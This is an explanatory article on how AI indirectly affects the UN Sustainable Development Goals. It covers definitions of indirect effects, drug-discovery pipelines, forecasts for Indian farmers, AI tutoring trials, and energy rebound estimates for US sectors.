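# Indirect effects of AI on the Sustainable Development Goals

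## The Sustainable Development Goals and what an indirect effect is

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 aims for human welfare and the environment, from ending poverty (Goal 1) to protecting life on land (Goal 15), with a deadline of 2030. All 193 member states of the United Nations adopted them in 2015, according to the United Nations' *'Shared blueprint for peace'* (2026). Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect a goal directly when somebody applies it to a task the goal names, for example when a clinic uses software to look for tuberculosis in X-rays. It can also change prices, jobs, research or public institutions, and so affect goals that its buyers did not have in mind. Researchers call these effects indirect, though they do not all use the word in the same way.

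### The goals and their progress

The 17 goals are broad headings that cover 169 targets, which are tracked by more than 230 statistics called indicators. Under Goal 1, for example, target 1.1 is about extreme poverty, and its indicator is the share of people who live on less than $3.00 a day, at 2021 prices and adjusted for what money buys in each country. Goal 8, "decent work and economic growth", has separate targets for growth, productivity, full employment, labour rights and young people who are neither working nor studying. Some of these can improve while others get worse, so a claim about AI's effect on Goal 8 means little unless it names a target.

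*The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (United Nations, 2026) assesses progress on 139 of the 169 targets and lacks enough trend data to judge the other 30. Of the 139, 15% are on track or already achieved, 21% show moderate progress, 32% show marginal progress, 17% have stagnated, and 15% have fallen below their 2015 starting point. The gaps in the data are widest for gender equality, cities, climate action, and peace and justice, where fewer than a third of the indicators have sufficient trend data. A large effect of AI on climate policy or the courts could therefore leave little trace in the official statistics.

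About 10% of the world's people, some 826 million, live in extreme poverty in 2026. That is only three percentage points less than in 2015, and the UN projects about 9% for 2030. In 2025, 2.1 billion people faced moderate or severe food insecurity, 527 million more than a decade earlier. Electricity reaches 92% of the population, which leaves 655 million people without it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fuel and industry hit a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025.

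These figures show what changed but not why. Government aid to poorer countries fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, and war in the Middle East disrupted trade in energy, fertiliser and food. Attributing a change in the figures to AI requires separating its effect from those of shocks this large.

### Two meanings of "indirect"

The older vocabulary comes from research on information technology and the environment. *Towards a conceptual framework of direct and indirect environmental effects of co-working* (2020) traces it to a taxonomy by Berkhout and Hertin with three layers, and Hilty, Arnfalk and colleagues (2006), in *The relevance of information and communication technologies for environmental sustainability*, give clear definitions of each:

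- First-order effects come from the physical existence of the technology: producing, running and disposing of the hardware.
- Second-order effects come from its use, when it changes a process such as manufacturing or transport and so raises or lowers the damage that process does.
- Third-order effects come in the medium or long term, as people change their habits and economies change their structure because the technology is reliably there.

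*Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to AI. The electricity a data centre draws is a first-order effect. An oil company's use of AI to find and pump oil more cheaply is second-order. If cheaper oil leads people to burn more, the extra burning is third-order.

Even within this tradition, the word "indirect" is used inconsistently. *A Methodology for Assessing the Environmental Effects Induced by ICT Services* (2020) describes one classification that calls everything beyond the hardware's own footprint indirect, and others that divide effects into first-order, second-order and "other". More usefully, it points out that the footprint is always a burden on the environment, whereas the effects beyond it can be good or bad.

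In 2021, the political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra used "indirect" in another sense. He calls an effect direct when applying AI affects a goal, and indirect when AI affects one goal and that goal then affects another. For instance, AI might speed up economic growth (Goal 8), and that growth might widen inequality (Goal 10). This definition does not depend on how far the effect is from the hardware or how long it takes.

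The two vocabularies apply the term "second-order" to different effects. Sætra's book *AI for the Sustainable Development Goals* treats "indirect" and "second-order" as synonyms. Hilty and colleagues also describe second-order effects as indirect, and if a factory uses AI to reduce its energy use, the saving is second-order in their scheme. In Sætra's sense the saving is direct, because the factory applied AI to what the goal measures.

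From here on, an indirect effect is a change in a target that happens through the response of markets, people or institutions, or through another goal. A direct effect is a change that follows from making, running or applying an AI system. The table shows how the three usages correspond.

| Change | Order of effect | Sætra's sense | Meaning used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre draws electricity | First | Direct | Direct |
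| A factory uses AI to trim its energy use | Second | Direct | Direct |
| Cheaper oil leads people to burn more | Third | Indirect only if another goal carries it | Indirect |
| Growth from AI widens inequality | Third | Indirect | Indirect |
| A data centre's demand raises its neighbours' power bills | No clear place | Indirect only if another goal carries it | Indirect |

As a rough test, an effect is direct if it would still occur with everyone's behaviour and all prices unchanged. A data centre's electricity use and the emissions from generating that electricity are therefore direct. Its neighbours' higher bills are indirect, because they occur only if the new demand raises the price. The test fails for physical links between goals. Carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic (target 14.3) without any change in behaviour, but this counts as indirect because the link runs from the climate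 goal to the oceans goal.

The choice of definition matters when people count effects. If AI speeds up growth and growth cuts poverty, a careless researcher counts the gain under both Goal 8 and Goal 1. Sætra raised this objection to the best-known tally, in which Vinuesa and colleagues found that AI could help 134 targets and hinder 59.

### Gains at one level, losses at another

Sætra also sorts effects by scale. The micro level covers people and groups within a country. The meso level covers a country, region or industry as a whole, and the macro level covers the wider economic system and differences between countries. Direct and indirect effects can occur at any level.

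Farming is one of Sætra's examples. AI-equipped machinery and crop monitoring are expensive. Farms in rich countries can afford them and become more productive, which is a gain at the meso level, while farmers in poor countries fall further behind, which is a loss at the macro level. Sætra presents this as a danger but does not quantify the gain or the loss.

Navigation apps are a more familiar case, which *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) works through for students. An app such as Waze computes the fastest route from live traffic data collected from its users' phones, so it works well only when very many people use it. It may suggest a residential street instead of the main road to save a driver a few minutes, and sometimes the saving is negligible. One driver on that street does no harm, but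 when thousands follow the same advice, the residents get traffic jams, noise and pollution, the road surface wears out faster, and the town pays for repairs. Heavy traffic can also endanger children outside schools and slow access to hospitals.

Both the driver's gain and the street's loss are real, but nobody in this case has established the net effect. Bellenguez and colleagues rely largely on press reports for the harms, and they allow that traffic overall might be better spread than before. France has tried to shift the balance with a 2022 law on navigation platforms, whose conditions include a journey-time saving of at least 10% for secondary routes. Sorting effects by level makes it harder to report the drivers' gain and leave out the street's loss, though it does not settle how many saved minutes outweigh a noisier street.

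### One chain, link by link

A furniture maker that starts using AI to plan its production might lower its prices, sell more and hire more people, which would reduce poverty. The higher sales might also increase energy use and emissions. Assessing these effects requires an estimate, for each step in the chain, of its size, its delay and its counterfactual (what would have happened without the AI). The numbers for the furniture maker below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

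**Productivity.** Suppose AI lets the firm make each chair with 10% less labour. The true figure is uncertain until the firm has paid for the software, trained its staff and reorganised the workshop, which may take a year or two. Part of the improvement might have come without AI, since the United Nations reports that output per worker grew worldwide by 1.8% a year from 2015 to 2019 and by 1.7% in 2025. The estimated effect on jobs also depends on whether a study compares the firm with a world in which no firm has AI or one in which only this firm lacks it, and studies can easily leave that choice unstated. An AI system that destroys jobs on the first comparison can save them on the second, because a firm without AI may lose jobs when rivals that have it undercut its prices.

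**Prices.** If labour makes up half the cost of a chair, a 10% saving in labour costs cuts the total cost by 5%. Economists call the share of a saving that reaches buyers the pass-through. It depends mostly on competition, and a firm with no serious rivals can keep the whole saving as profit. With a pass-through of 80%, the price falls by 4%, though contracts and price lists can delay the change. Tariffs and disrupted shipping routes have also been pushing costs up, so the AI saving may only make the price rise less than it otherwise would have.

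**Sales.** The rise in sales depends on the elasticity of demand, which is unknown. This is the percentage change in sales when the price changes by 1%. If it is 1.5, the 4% price cut raises chair sales by 6%. Some of those buyers would otherwise have bought from another furniture maker, so the industry's sales rise less than the firm's. People also replace chairs slowly, so the full response may take years.

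The firm now makes 6% more chairs with 10% less labour in each, so it needs 4.6% fewer hours of work (1.06 × 0.90 = 0.954). With an elasticity of 3 instead of 1.5, sales rise by 12% and hours rise by 0.8%. Whether hours rise or fall depends on the elasticity, which the firm does not know in advance. If each chair takes as much energy as before, energy use rises by 6% in the first case and 12% in the second. In the first case, the firm therefore uses more energy and employs fewer people.

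Working hours can change within weeks, but adding a production line takes much longer. The energy comparison also needs a baseline that falls over time, because the world's energy use per dollar of output was already falling by about 1.4% a year between 2015 and 2023. In world manufacturing, jobs follow output only loosely. Between 2015 and 2025, manufacturing value added per person rose by 18.1%, while manufacturing's share of employment fell from 14.3% to 13.7%.

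A new job reduces extreme poverty only if it goes to a very poor household and pays enough. Sub-Saharan Africa is home to 71% of the world's extreme poor, so extra hiring in a European workshop does almost nothing for target 1.1. In 2025, 284 million people had a job and were still extremely poor. Extra output does not automatically raise wages either. The United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) records a decade-long decline in the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers. The UN already expects extreme poverty to fall from 10% today to about 9% by 2030, so AI's contribution is any difference from that path. Its effect on emissions depends on how the extra electricity is generated, which is unknown.

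The uncertainties multiply along the chain. If the low and high estimates differ by a factor of two at each of five links, the final estimates can differ by a factor of 32. Hilty and colleagues faced the same difficulty with older technology but still thought it worth tracing causes. They argued that extrapolating exact past data can be "precisely wrong" when the system itself is changing, whereas a causal model has a chance of being "roughly right". They added that such a model's results hold only under its assumptions about outside factors such as economic growth and population.

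The delays also add up. Suppose the furniture maker starts reorganising in December 2026 and takes two years, prices and sales take another year to adjust, and new capacity and hiring take two more. The first wages from the extra jobs then arrive at the end of 2031, after the goals have expired. Statistics add a further delay. The 2026 progress report's latest figures for energy intensity and research spending are from 2023. A data centre, by contrast, uses electricity from the day its servers start. An assessment at the 2030 deadline will include most of that electricity use but miss much of what the slower chains produce, good or bad.

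## Faster research and changed learning

Research is among the slowest indirect routes, but it may be the most important. The argument starts from target 9.5, under which countries agreed to strengthen scientific research. New medicines serve Goal 3 (health), hardier crops serve Goal 2 (hunger) and cheaper batteries serve Goal 7 (energy), so anything that speeds up research in general should help all three. On this view, AI's biggest contribution against hunger or malaria may come from laboratories rather than from software used on farms or in clinics.

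AI is already helping with the early stages of research. The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI gave examples in its preliminary report of July 2026, which Dickinson summarises in *AI explained*. AI has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and has sped up work on drugs, vaccines and antibiotic resistance. But researchers must still turn a predicted structure into a treatment before it improves anyone's health.

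The official statistics for target 9.5 are a poor guide to whether AI is speeding up research, because they measure effort, as research spending as a share of national income and the number of researchers per million people. If AI let a laboratory make the same discoveries with half the staff, the second figure would fall. Research on the goals has not usually used AI to speed up experiments. Gohr, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in sustainable development research*, reviewed 792 articles, most from before 2024. Of the 291 uses of AI they sorted by purpose, 91 were for forecasting and only 12 were for faster experimentation. Among the most cited work, they found no empirical study that applied AI to poverty.

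### From a molecule to a patient

Medicines are the clearest example of the chain. Researchers first look for a protein that drives a disease, then for a molecule that acts on it. They test the best molecules in cells and animals, and a molecule that does well becomes a preclinical candidate. Trials in people follow in three phases. The table gives rough figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces.

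| Phase | People | Main question | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it beat the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

After that, a regulator has to approve the drug, a factory has to make it, and a patient or a health service has to pay for it. Finally, a clinic needs the drug in stock and somebody trained to prescribe it.

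AI has shortened the early stages of drug development. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says it reaches a preclinical candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, against 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods, a comparison the company chose itself. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, give a saving of 30% to 70% for the early steps, but caution that such figures are industry reports or modelled estimates. Even a large saving at this stage is a smaller share of the total development time. If discovery takes three years and the trials take five, cutting discovery to 15 months shortens the total by a little over a fifth.

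OpenAI's protein-design results from November 2026 also belong to this early stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done by specialised biology software. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the numbers. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound, including at least one for each target. The specialised model RFdiffusion reached 19% in its original paper, though that was a separate experiment. OpenAI's models did better at revising existing proteins. When they rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 of 182 versions bound.

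Binding is a modest test, since a protein can bind to the right partner and still be useless or toxic as a medicine. The new tools let researchers make many more attempts. Biohub, a research organisation, reports that its design software completed a computer search for binding proteins in days instead of several months or years.

Only trials can show whether patients benefit. The most informative case so far is rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease scars the lungs, and patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein the drug targets, TNIK, and to design the molecule. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, going from choosing the protein to naming a preclinical candidate took roughly 18 months.

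*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. The researchers randomly assigned patients to one of three doses or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received what. The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of the treated patients had at least one adverse event, against 71% on placebo, and the most common reasons for stopping treatment were liver problems and diarrhoea. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98 ml (95% confidence interval 11 to 186) in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20 ml (−116 to 76) in the 17 on placebo. The difference is about 119 ml, give or take roughly 130 ml. This result is promising, but the trial was very small and chance could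 still explain the difference, so it does not yet show that the drug works.

Insilico announced a phase 3 trial in July 2026, with 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. Even if every patient had started that month, treatment would not end until the summer of 2027. Designing the molecule faster does not shorten those 52 weeks, because the disease scars the lungs slowly and doctors need that time to see whether they keep working.

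Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. In a phase 3 trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on a rival drug (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). *Q&A* (Chovatiya, 2026) describes two more phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026).

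No drug labelled "AI-discovered" had full FDA approval as of October 2026, and zasocitinib could become the first. Whether it deserves the label is disputed. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Zasocitinib has produced the field's strongest clinical result, but no one knows how much longer Nimbus would have needed without the machine learning.

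AI can make drugs quicker to find, and it may also make them more likely to pass phase 1 trials, though apparently not phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* discusses an analysis of around sixty molecules from AI companies. Some 80% to 90% passed phase 1, well above the industry's historical average, but only about 40% passed phase 2, which is ordinary. The explanation offered is that phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, which AI designs well, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen protein helps the patient, which depends on biology that nobody understands well enough yet. The sample is small and far from random.

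By the FDA's rough figures, of 1,000 drugs that enter phase 1, 700 pass it, about 231 also pass phase 2, and 58 to 69 pass all three phases. If AI raises the phase 1 pass rate to 85%, and the extra drugs are as likely as the rest to pass the later phases, 70 to 84 would pass all three, a gain of 12 to 15. Khairil and colleagues see no such gain yet. They put the overall odds of approval for drugs developed with AI at 8% to 12%, about the same as for conventional drugs.

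AI has had the least effect on the last stages, which matter most for the goals. Goal 3 targets maternal and child deaths, AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, whereas rentosertib treats a disease of old age and zasocitinib treats a skin condition that rarely kills. Companies develop drugs for patients who can pay, and a cheaper search for molecules changes that only if it lowers the cost of a malaria drug enough for charities and governments to fund it. AI may also lower some production costs, though this doesn't help a clinic that has no budget or no nurse. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* reports a 40% cut in the cost of one laboratory method of making proteins, which OpenAI achieved using an automated laboratory run with Ginkgo Bioworks.

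Crops and energy technology face similar waits. A plant breeder needs several growing seasons to learn how a new variety copes with drought, and a new battery material needs a factory. (AI can also save energy in existing equipment, a separate route with its own complications.)

### More output than the next stage can absorb

When one stage of a process speeds up and the next does not, work piles up between them. Insilico has named 31 preclinical candidates. Regulators have cleared 13 of these for human trials, and one drug has reached phase 3. Much of this drop is normal, since most candidates are not good enough to become medicines. But hospitals and patients with rare diseases can take part in only so many trials, so a tenfold increase in candidates would not lead to a tenfold increase in medicines.

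Scientific publishing is already under strain. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education.

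This is evidence against counting papers as a measure of progress, and weaker evidence that AI slows science down. Large numbers of weak papers take up reviewers' time and can make good work harder to find, but AI may also help people search and check the papers, and submission counts can't show which effect is larger. For the Sustainable Development Goals, the useful measure would be how long a sound finding takes to reach somebody who can act on it.

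### Forecasts that reach farmers

Weather forecasts affect people through a much shorter chain of events, and researchers have followed one from end to end. Farmers in India must decide how much land to plant, and with what, before they know when the monsoon will start. *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 250 villages in Telangana. Villages were randomly assigned to receive a forecast of the monsoon's start, an offer of insurance against a bad start, or neither. The forecast arrived about 40 days before the rains, and tests against past years suggest it is right about 73% of the time. It came from climate scientists in Potsdam, so the trial measures what a good forecast is worth to farmers, whether or not AI produces it.

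The researchers measured each link in turn:

- **Belief.** After the forecast, farmers' expected start date was 26% closer to the predicted one than in the control villages.
- **Planting.** For farmers who had expected an early monsoon, the forecast was bad news, and they planted 22% less land than similar farmers without it. Those who had expected a late one planted 21% more land, spent 31% more on farming and were 33% more likely to grow cash crops.
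- **Harvest.** Output fell by 25% in the first group and rose by 22% in the second, though the rise is statistically uncertain.
- **Profit.** Here the chain broke. Farm profit fell by about $400 (40%) among the farmers who had cut back, but it did not rise among those who had expanded.
- **Food.** Across all the forecast villages, food consumption per person was 7% higher than in the control villages.

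A flood explains at least part of the missing profit. Heavy rain in early July destroyed crops in Telangana, and the farmers who had expanded lost more because they had planted more valuable crops. Among the 46% of farmers unaffected by the flood, profits changed in line with planting, roughly as expected. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

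The food result matters most for Goal 2, and it is large for something as cheap as a forecast. But it comes from a single season with an average monsoon and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Non-food spending did not change. Some farmers gained by farming less and putting more effort into other businesses, so a study that measured only harvests would have counted part of the benefit as a loss.

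AI forecasts have since gone out on a far larger scale. Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India* describes sending AI forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states in May and June 2025. In the state of Odisha, randomly chosen areas also got recorded phone calls. Comparing them with the other areas can show whether calls help farmers remember and use a forecast, but not what the forecast itself achieved, because both groups received it.

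The Telangana gains may not carry over in full. The AI forecasts came two to four weeks before the rains, which leaves less time to rent land or buy different seed. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, also points out that sophisticated forecasts often don't reach such farmers. Wider use could shrink the gains too. A few hundred villages cannot affect the price of cotton, but if millions of farmers plant it in response to the same good forecast, the price may fall. If food prices fell in the same way, city households could benefit.

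### Learning as a route to earnings and health

Education takes longer to bring benefits than a forecast or even a drug. People who learn more at school tend to earn more and look after their health better as adults, so progress on Goal 4 should eventually help Goals 1, 3 and 8. Experiments suggest that AI could strengthen this effect by tutoring pupils, or weaken it by doing their work for them.

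The most encouraging result for poor countries comes from a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria, where secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, while teachers guided them. The World Bank paper *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that pupils randomly assigned a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those without one on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English alone was about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

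The World Bank team equates the programme's effect of 0.31 standard deviations with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That equivalent is large partly because pupils learn little in an ordinary year, only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations by the same conversion. The control group had no after-school lessons, so the trial shows that the whole package (extra hours, a teacher, a computer and the AI) worked, but not how much the AI added. A third group with the same hours and teachers but no chatbot would have shown that.

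An experiment in a Turkish high school came closer to isolating the AI's effect. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2025) followed nearly a thousand pupils through several mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and they then sat a test without any help. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks, some had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, without giving the full answer.

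Pupils using the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, but 17% lower on the test, when they no longer had access to it. Many had used it to ask for the answers. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127%, yet its users did about as well on the test as pupils who had never had AI. Careful design therefore removed the harm but did not produce a measurable gain. Practice scores were a poor guide to learning, although they are the data a school or software company can most easily collect.

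GPT-4 also made many mistakes on these problems, and current models make far fewer. It is hard to say whether pupils would learn more as a result, because they would pick up fewer wrong methods from the chatbot but have even less reason to check its answers.

Other studies do not settle the matter, mostly because so few can test cause and effect. A Stanford review from November 2026, which Education Week described in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, found that 52 of 1,686 papers, about 3%, could do so. Pupils generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, which fits the Turkish result, but neither use helped consistently.

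Even a perfect trial of this kind would not show how AI affects learning in the long run. A test on the same day measures what pupils can do while the lesson is fresh, and they forget some of it within weeks. The test also covers the topics of the lesson, whereas people at work have to apply what they know to unfamiliar problems. A short trial also cannot detect slow changes in habits. A pupil who asks a chatbot whenever a problem gets difficult may do well during a six-week trial but lack the patience to work anything out alone after doing this for six years.

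Early test scores can also understate a programme's lasting benefits. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, followed American children who had been placed by chance in better or worse early classes. The benefit of a good class faded from later test scores but reappeared in the children's adult earnings. A tutoring programme whose effect on scores vanishes after a year might still have taught something that lasts, such as persistence.

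It has also become less certain how much skills will raise earnings. Estimates of what an extra year of learning adds to wages come from economies in which people wrote and calculated without AI. If AI does this work, employers may pay less for those skills and more for others, and a drop in entry-level hiring would leave fewer jobs in which young people can finish learning. The trials that could settle this have barely begun. A Nigerian pupil who was 15 when the World Bank programme ran in 2024 will be 21 at the goals' deadline in 2030, too young for her wages to show what the tutoring was worth.

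## Efficiency, rebound and growth in energy use

AI can save energy in existing equipment, which can advance the goals much sooner than developing new medicines or crops. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA) in April 2026, describes an AI tool in Brazil that forecasts conditions inside a blast furnace, helping operators use less energy per tonne of iron. But using less energy also makes iron cheaper, so people buy more of it. Making the extra iron uses up part of the energy saved, an effect economists call rebound.

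*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) gives the usual measure of rebound, which is the percentage of the expected energy saving that is not achieved. If an AI system is expected to save 20 units of energy but saves only 15 because output grew, the rebound is 5 out of 20, or 25%. At 100% the whole saving is lost, and above 100% total energy use rises, which economists call backfire. The term "Jevons paradox" strictly refers only to backfire. It is named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Many works on AI, including *Expert Assessment* (2025), use the term for any rebound, which implies that the whole saving is lost even when only part of it is.

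### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

| Rebound | AI example | Goals most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: people use more of what became cheaper | Self-driving taxis cost less per trip, so people take more trips | 11 (cities), 13 (climate) |
| Indirect: people spend the saved money or time on something else | A household robot frees an afternoon, and its owner drives to the shops | 12 (consumption), 13 |
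| Economy-wide: prices, incomes and industries adjust together | Firms everywhere cut their costs with AI, then produce and invest more | 7 (energy), 12, 13 |

Even direct rebound is an indirect effect of AI under the earlier definition, because it depends on how people respond to a lower price.

AI has become far more efficient while its energy use has grown. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a company figure that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini took 33 times less energy after a year. The IEA estimates that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Even so, data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025. If each task took a tenth of the energy and the total still rose by half, these data centres did about 15 times as much work. Not all of that growth is rebound, because the models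 also became more capable and people would have used them more even if each prompt had used as much energy as before. The share due to rebound cannot be calculated from electricity totals.

Indirect rebound is harder to see because the extra energy use occurs elsewhere. *Expert Assessment* describes a "spare time" version, in which a robot does the housework and its owner uses the free hours to shop or travel. Similarly, an accountant who finishes work early thanks to AI may drive to the coast, and a study of the office software would not count the petrol used.

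Economy-wide rebound includes both of these, as well as changes in wages, investment and the mix of industries. Researchers usually estimate it with a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. They run the model with and without an efficiency improvement and compare the energy use. The results vary widely. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* cites long-run estimates, neither of them about AI, of 38.3% for innovations in the oil industry and 87% for a 5% efficiency improvement across Spain. With a rebound of 87%, an expected saving of 5% shrinks to 0.65%.

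Rebound can improve one official indicator while making another worse. The indicator for target 7.3, on energy efficiency, is the energy a country uses per dollar of output. If AI raises output by 4% and energy use by 3%, this indicator improves even though the country burns more fuel and probably emits more greenhouse gas, which counts against Goal 13. Similarly, under target 12.2, which covers materials, factories can use less steel in each product but more in total. Target 11.6 covers air quality in cities, which worsens if cheap taxis add traffic, though less so if the taxis are electric.

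Rebound can also support the goals. When greater efficiency lets a poor family afford to heat its home properly for the first time, its energy use and welfare both rise. This is in line with target 7.1, which aims for affordable energy for everyone.

*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that only 11% looked at systemic effects such as rebound. Of the studies of particular applications, 92% were positive about AI, compared with 53% of the studies of systemic effects. These percentages don't measure the size of the effects, and researchers tend to write application studies about tools designed to help. Still, judging AI by the number of favourable papers would give a far too optimistic picture.

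### How much extra activity cancels a saving

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, try to work out what remains after rebound in the United States. For each sector of the economy they use this formula:

**ΔE = αE[(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1] + E_new**

- ΔE is the change in the sector's energy use.
- E is the energy the sector uses in work that AI could affect.
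- α (alpha) is the depth of adoption, from 0 (no AI) to 1 (AI in all the work it could affect).
- η (eta) is the efficiency gain, the fraction by which AI cuts the energy needed for each unit of output.
- ε (epsilon) is the growth in activity that follows from lower costs.
- E_new is the energy used by services that did not exist before AI.

The bracket is calculated in the same way as the furniture maker's hours, with energy in place of labour. After adoption, each unit of output takes (1 − η) times as much energy as before, and the sector produces (1 + ε) times as many units. Their product is the new energy use as a multiple of the old, and subtracting 1 gives the proportional change. With full adoption (α = 1), no new services (E_new = 0), an efficiency gain of 20% and 50% more activity, energy use is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times its old level, a rise of 20%.

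Energy use breaks even when the bracket equals zero, so (1 − η)(1 + ε) = 1. Solving for ε gives the breakeven growth in activity, ε* = η/(1 − η). A 20% efficiency gain is cancelled out if activity grows by 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Adoption depth doesn't affect this breakeven point, and partial adoption makes the change in energy use smaller without altering its direction.

It is easy to confuse ε with the rebound percentage, which I'll call R in the algebra below only for brevity.

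The extra activity uses ε(1 − η)E of energy, and the expected saving was ηE, so R = ε(1 − η)/η. In the example above, R is 0.5 × 0.8/0.2, or 200%, which is a large backfire. With the same efficiency gain, a more ordinary rebound of 50% would mean only 12.5% more activity, and energy use would fall by 10%.

### An estimate for the United States

He and colleagues start from jobs, because researchers have already scored occupations for their exposure to AI, meaning the share of tasks that AI could perform or speed up. They assign each occupation to commercial buildings, industry, or commercial and freight transport, leaving out private cars. They then multiply the average exposure of each sector's workers by the sector's energy use, taken from government surveys. Industry, for example, uses 18.9 quadrillion British thermal units (Q) a year and has an average exposure of 24%, so 4.5 Q counts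 as exposed. One Q is about 293 terawatt-hours.

This step is crude, because a clerk who answers emails faster does not reduce the gas a furnace burns. A second version of the estimate therefore gives more weight to people who run machines or drive lorries and less to office workers. This cuts the exposed energy in commercial buildings from 4.2 Q to 1.2 Q but hardly changes the figures for the other two sectors or the final total.

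They then distinguish between tasks that AI takes over and tasks in which it assists a worker. Taking over a task saves 10% to 55% of the energy, and assisting saves 3% to 15%. Assisting saves less because a building's heating and lights stay on when a worker finishes early. Activity grows by 30% to 100% where AI takes over and by 2% to 20% where it assists. Finally, they multiply this growth by a number for how strongly demand in the sector responds to lower costs, which is 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings and 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport. The number is lower for buildings because cheaper heating doesn't lead firms to rent many more offices, whereas customers buy more goods and freight services when prices fall.

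With the central values for industry, AI takes over 33% of the exposed tasks and assists with 67%, so the efficiency gain is 0.33 × 40% + 0.67 × 7.5%, or about 18%. Activity grows by 2 × (0.33 × 55% + 0.67 × 11%), or about 51%. Energy use therefore changes by 0.82 × 1.51 − 1, a rise of about 24%, or about 1.1 Q on a base of 4.5 Q.

To allow for uncertainty, He and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values for all seven parameters 10,000 times. The table gives the median results at full adoption and the range containing the middle 90% of the draws. E_new is zero throughout.

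| Sector | Energy use (Q) | Exposed to AI (Q) | Median change (Q) | 90% range (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 6.8 | 4.2 | −0.22 | −0.50 to +0.08 |
| Industry | 18.9 | 4.5 | +1.25 | +0.49 to +2.19 |
| Commercial and freight transport | 10.2 | 3.4 | +1.12 | +0.40 to +2.02 |
| Total | 35.9 | 12.1 | +2.16 | +0.52 to +4.12 |

The total is about 6% of the three sectors' energy use and more than three times the electricity that US data centres used in 2023. But the data-centre comparison is between a future with full adoption and data centres as they were in 2023. At a quarter of full adoption, the increase is 0.54 Q.

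Even the smaller figure assumes that all sectors adopt AI at the same pace, and so far they have not. Records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work suggest an exposure of 17% in commercial buildings and about 1% or less in industry and transport. If each sector's energy use changes at its estimated rate in proportion to this exposure, the present net effect is about +0.01 Q, because savings in buildings almost exactly offset increases elsewhere. On these estimates, the large increase would occur only if industry and transport caught up in adopting AI.

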